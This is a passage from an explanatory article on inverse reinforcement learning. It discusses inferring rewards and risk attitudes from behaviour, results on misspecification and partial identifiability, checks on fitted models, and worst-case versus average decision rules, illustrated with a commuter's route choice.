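A commuter who prefers the lottery in the second question either has the odds wrong or distrusts them, and the third question shows which. A commuter who thinks jams are common will bet on a jam, but one who plans for the worst won't, because they now fear that a jam is unlikely. A commuter who bets on a clear road in the second question knows the odds, so the observer can skip to the fourth. With a one in 20 chance of a jam, the motorway scores 45 minutes for the CVaR commuter and about 35.5 for the one who minds squared time, so only the CVaR commuter stays on the back road.

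The announcement must come last, because it would correct the false belief and remove the distrust that the bets are meant to detect. The sequence also works only because the list is short. A commuter who enjoys the back road and also dreads bad days would give the same first answer as one who only enjoys it, so an observer who stopped there would miss the dread.

### When people change between questions

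The questions identify a commuter's reward and attitude only if both stay the same across all the answers. Without that assumption, an observer could explain any set of answers by assigning the commuter a different reward for each question. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because each one would add another reward to infer. This is a milder version of the problem posed by the planner that ignores its reward.

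Economists have long defended the assumption that preferences are stable. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* recounts George Stigler and Gary Becker's argument that changes in circumstances such as prices and incomes can explain apparent changes in taste. The argument helps an observer who decides in advance which circumstances matter, but adding a new circumstance after every surprise can make any behaviour look consistent with stable preferences.

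The evidence on whether attitudes to risk are stable over time is mixed. The same study cites a review by Chuang and Schechter, who concluded that they are moderately stable. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Stability varied considerably with the kind of measure, the area of life and the person's age. Self-reports were more stable than choices in behavioural tasks, which is a problem for methods that rely on choices. Different measures also agreed poorly with each other.

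*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives the usual standards as a correlation of at least 0.8 when people repeat the same test and 0.5 between different tests of the same thing. When Tversky and Kahneman's students repeated a test, the correlation was only 0.55. If their inconsistencies were random slips, averaging four answers would raise it to about 0.83. But averaging can't help if a person's attitude differs in another kind of task. An observer who wants to predict someone's driving should therefore measure their attitude while they drive rather than infer it from lotteries.

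Even that may not be enough. Chen and colleagues wanted to compare their two methods on the same drivers, but decided against it because participants tended to change their driving style between sessions to do better.

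## Checking an inferred reward and attitude for a wrong model

No assumed planner describes a real person exactly. Drivers who change their style between sessions, for instance, don't fit a model with a fixed attitude. Errors in the planner lead to compensating errors in the inferred reward. The commuter who dreads bad days takes the back road to avoid them, but an observer who assumes they care only about averages must conclude that they enjoy the road. The observer will still predict their route correctly on every ordinary morning, even though the inferred reward is wrong.

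### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such errors do no harm. They represent the observer's model as a function $f$ that turns a reward into a policy, and the demonstrator's real way of choosing as another function $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on a reward $R_h$ that explains it:

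$$f(R_h)=g(R^*).$$

They call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the mistake about the planner does not matter.
- Whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the two rewards are also equivalent, so the model works when it is correct.
- $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, so the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.
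- $f$ and $g$ differ.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the errors that three common models tolerate under each meaning. The maximum-entropy model is the softmax agent of the soft Bellman equation, which expects its later choices to be noisy too. The Boltzmann model applies the softmax rule to ordinary optimal values, as if the agent would make no mistakes after the current choice.

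| Observer's model | Errors tolerated if only the optimal policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of demonstrator, but it tolerates a risk-averse one only if caution never changes which action they take most often. The commuter who dreads bad days fails this condition, because they usually take the back road even though the motorway is faster on average.

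A wrong noise level is harmless when the observer infers only a reward, because it just rescales that reward and leaves the ranking of policies the same. It matters more when the observer also infers an entropic attitude, because $\theta$ depends on the scale of the costs. Someone who compares $\theta$ between two people could then mistake a difference in noise for a difference in caution.

### Small errors with large effects

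*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor or set of transition probabilities does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed otherwise in 2023. The paper measures error by a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. A model is $\epsilon$-robust if the inferred reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one. For any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the standard models are not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5.

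Their example for the discount factor has three states. An agent at A can go straight to C for no reward, or go through B. Let $r_1$ be the reward for going from A to B and $r_2$ the reward from B to C, so the detour is worth $r_1+\gamma r_2$. If $r_1=1$, $r_2=0$, the agent's discount factor is 0.90 and its noise level is 1, it takes the detour 73% of the time.

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can explain this with any rewards for which $r_1+0.91\,r_2=1$, such as $r_1=-181$ and $r_2=200$. These rewards fit perfectly, but with the correct discount factor of 0.9 they make the detour worth $-181+180=-1$, so an error of 0.01 reverses the preference and implies that the agent should take the direct route 73% of the time. If the observer had assumed the correct discount factor, every reward that fitted would have made the detour worth 1.

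The reversal occurs only when large rewards nearly cancel. If the observer knows that neither reward exceeds 10 in magnitude, the detour's value at the correct discount factor must lie between about 0.9 and 1.1, and the error is harmless. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid the problem, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. Ordinary choices can involve large rewards that nearly cancel, such as paying for a degree in order to earn more later.

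An error in the transition probabilities has a similar effect. On a slippery grid, suppose an agent who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for moving diagonally. Both average 1, so a risk-neutral agent behaves the same way under either. On a grid that isn't slippery, an agent who tries to go right always moves straight, so it gets 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

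The sensitivity to the discount factor remains under a risk-sensitive model. The proof requires only that reward shaping leave behaviour unchanged. If the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, every possible outcome of an action gains the same $\Phi(s)$. An agent that uses a coherent or entropic risk measure at each step, or plans for the worst case, therefore ranks its actions as before, so the theorem applies to it too.

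Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. An agent who chooses one of two actions 51% of the time is easy to confuse with one who chooses it 49% of the time, even though their preferences are opposite. Confusing them matters little if both are nearly indifferent, but the distance used to compare rewards doesn't depend on the strength of the preference. Considering only rewards of a fixed size doesn't help, because shaping terms that don't affect behaviour can account for most of a reward's size.

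These are worst-case results, in which a single pair of badly matched rewards can break the guarantee, so typical errors may be much smaller. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging guarantee for softmax demonstrators. If a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own. This guarantee covers a person who is slightly wrong about the goal, but it is less likely to cover a robust agent, because the reward adjustment that imitates robustness changes with the stakes and the odds.

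### Attitudes that no ordinary reward can express

Some attitudes to risk guarantee that a risk-neutral model is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked whether a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current step, could make a risk-neutral agent care about a curved utility of its total return. They proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The square root, logarithm, exponential and quadratic of a return are not linear in that return, so no Markovian reward has any of them as its return.

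A neutral reward can still reproduce a cautious agent's policy exactly, because the theorem concerns the ranking of all trajectories, while reproducing a policy only requires putting that policy at the top. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy based on the current state is optimal for some reward, such as a reward for following that policy.

The person with a square-root utility in the earlier example takes a sure €50 over an even chance of €150 when their wallet is empty, although the gamble is worth €75 on average. If every recorded choice was made with an empty wallet, a risk-neutral model that adds a €30 bonus for the sure option explains them all. Once the person has €1,000, they gamble, but the model still predicts that they will take the €50.

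As an exception to the theorem, a Markovian reward can express any curve if every state has only one possible history, as in a tree of decisions. Adding the running total $y$ to the state has a similar effect when there is no discounting. Rewards of $U(y+r)-U(y)$ at each step then sum to the utility of the whole return, provided that $U(0)=0$. But the observer must already know the curve to construct such a reward. Skalse and Abate add that a reward built for one tree would not produce the same behaviour in another environment.

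### Checks on a fitted model

It makes sense to start with simulated agents, because they are the only ones whose true reward and attitude the observer knows. The observer chooses a reward and an attitude, simulates as many decisions as the real records contain, and compares the estimates with the chosen values. The method fails this test if it predicts choices correctly but its estimates vary widely between runs. One run might show a strong dislike of jams and little risk aversion, and the next the reverse. In that case, the observer can't separate reward from attitude using these records, and more records of the same kind won't help. The observer should also simulate agents who don't fit the model. If the method reports risk aversion in agents who are risk-neutral but mistaken about the odds, it could make the same error with people.

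With real people, the observer can next compare the attitude model's predictions on held-out behaviour with those of a neutral model. It is best to hold out whole situations, because neighbouring moments of one drive are nearly identical. The neutral model needs the same features and noise, and enough freedom to represent mistaken beliefs, which the baseline in the driving study lacked. The attitude model fails if it predicts no better than the neutral one. If it improves predictions equally where nothing is at risk, that suggests the extra parameters are simply adding flexibility.

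A model can pass this check even if the observer has divided the behaviour wrongly between reward and attitude, because errors in the two that cancel out in the training conditions also cancel out in held-out data from the same conditions. A planner that produces the same behaviour for every reward can also pass.

An example from *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* illustrates the same point about beliefs. An AI system chooses between two treatments and knows that A helps 60% of patients and B 40%. An observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the system's beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, including how outcomes vary with blood pressure. In one model, A would help 80% of the new patients and B 20%, while in the other, A would help 40% and B 80%. Across all models that fit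 the data, A's advantage ranges from −40 to 80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either choice. The observer is more likely to be able to rule one out if many of the original patients already had that blood pressure.

The observer therefore needs to test the model under changed dynamics. The robust agent from earlier could choose a safe action or risk reaching a bad state. At the original 10% chance of that state, a neutral model could match the agent's choices perfectly by lowering the risky action's reward. The table shows what happens when the true chance changes but the size of the agent's uncertainty set, measured by relative entropy, stays the same.

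| True chance of the bad state | Robust agent takes the risk | Neutral model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% (original data) | 77% | 77% |
| 30% | 27% | 35% |

The neutral model underestimates how often the agent takes the risk when there is no danger and overestimates it when the danger is greater. This pattern of errors suggests that the inferred reward partly reflects the agent's attitude to uncertainty. Detecting it takes a few hundred choices at the new odds, so a short test could easily miss it.

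Another check uses all the rewards and attitudes that fit, not just the best estimate. From these, the observer calculates the highest and lowest answers to the practical question, such as how much better one plan is than another for the person. The check fails if the range includes both large benefits and large harms. This is likely when the question concerns new transition probabilities, because a reward that fits the old behaviour can imply any payoff where the probabilities have changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the rewards that fit can also be as far apart as possible when the discount factor changes, even if the model of the agent is correct.

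A small range can also be misleading. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine data from several imperfect demonstrators. The observer declares how far each demonstrator's return might fall short of the best, and the method keeps only the rewards consistent with every declaration. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the set is guaranteed to contain the true reward only if the declarations are correct.

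The cautious commuter's choice adds four minutes a day to travel time. An observer who assumes that the commuter loses at most two minutes will exclude "wants short journeys" and keep "enjoys the back road". The observer would know that something was wrong if no reward fit, but might not notice if a few wrong rewards did. A constant reward always fits, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to choose a useful one.

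The last check is to fit a rival model of the attitude and compare the inferred rewards. An analyst who has fitted a CVaR model might also fit an entropic model, a worst-case model and a neutral model with mistaken beliefs. If the models predict behaviour equally well but give different rewards, the inferred reward depends on the analyst's choice of model. In the driving study, for example, the two models gave different estimates of how much one participant cared about keeping up. Similar rewards are reassuring only if the models would err in different ways, and two versions of CVaR probably would not.

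### Acting when several answers remain

Even after these checks, several explanations may fit, and a helper may still have to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing approaches into three groups. The most common is to pick any reward that fits and act as if it were true, which works only by luck. A helper can instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, or the one with the smallest average loss.

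Suppose a helper must choose the commuter's route and has narrowed the explanations down to three. The table gives the loss from each route in minutes. Under each explanation, a route's score is the certain journey time that the commuter would find equally bad, so the losses are comparable. This score counts the commuter's dread of bad days as part of what the commuter wants.

| Explanation | Loss from the motorway | Loss from the back road |
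| --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoys the back road, worth 5 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Overestimates the chance of a jam | 0 | 4 |
| Dreads bad days (CVaR at 0.2) | 20 | 0 |
| Worst case | 20 | 4 |
| Plain average | 7 | 1.3 |

The helper chooses the back road under both rules here. If the helper is 90% sure that the commuter overestimates jams and gives 5% to each of the other explanations, the average loss is about 1 minute for the motorway and 3.6 minutes for the back road. The helper would then choose the motorway under the average rule, but still the back road under the worst-case rule. The worst-case rule is safer when the helper has no good basis for the probabilities, but one far-fetched explanation can determine the choice. The helper might do better by telling the commuter the true odds, which helps if the commuter is mistaken and does no harm under the other two explanations.

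*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops the worst-case rule and gives an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much more one policy is worth to a person than another. Rob-ReL finds the smallest and largest differences among the rewards that fit the data and returns the midpoint, so its error is at most half the range. In the paper's simulation, Alice attaches different values to objects on a three-lane road, and always steering right is worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left. One set of demonstrations and five comparisons leave a range from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, whereas choosing an arbitrary reward that fits the data allows an error of up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the data don't establish which policy Alice prefers.

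With enough data, Rob-ReL's error is, with high probability, at most half the true range plus a small tolerance, and its estimate of that half-range is accurate to within the same tolerance. The guarantee requires that some reward satisfy every constraint with slack, and that the information about the person be correct. In particular, the demonstrator's average return must fall short of the best by no more than the observer has declared. The observer can allow for a risk-averse demonstrator by declaring a larger shortfall, which widens the range. However, the method still judges policies by their average return, so it does not guarantee which policy is better by a risk-averse person's standard.

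For carrying behaviour over to a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average rule because the worst case can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. The average has a convenient shortcut. For a policy $\pi$ with expected return $J^\pi(r)$ under reward $r$, the average loss over the fitting rewards is

$$E_r\Big[\max_{\pi'}J^{\pi'}(r)-J^{\pi}(r)\Big]=E_r\Big[\max_{\pi'}J^{\pi'}(r)\Big]-J^{\pi}(\bar r),$$

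where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the helper only has to plan with $\bar r$.

The result depends on how the helper weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They propose weights that avoid this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average, which an observer can estimate from demonstrations alone. Their guarantee covers the accuracy of that estimate, not how close the average is to the person's true reward, and it assumes that one of the three standard models describes the person correctly.

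The shortcut of averaging the rewards first also works only because expected return is linear in the reward. CVaR is not linear in the reward, so a helper who is unsure about both the reward and the attitude has to score each plan under every remaining combination of the two.
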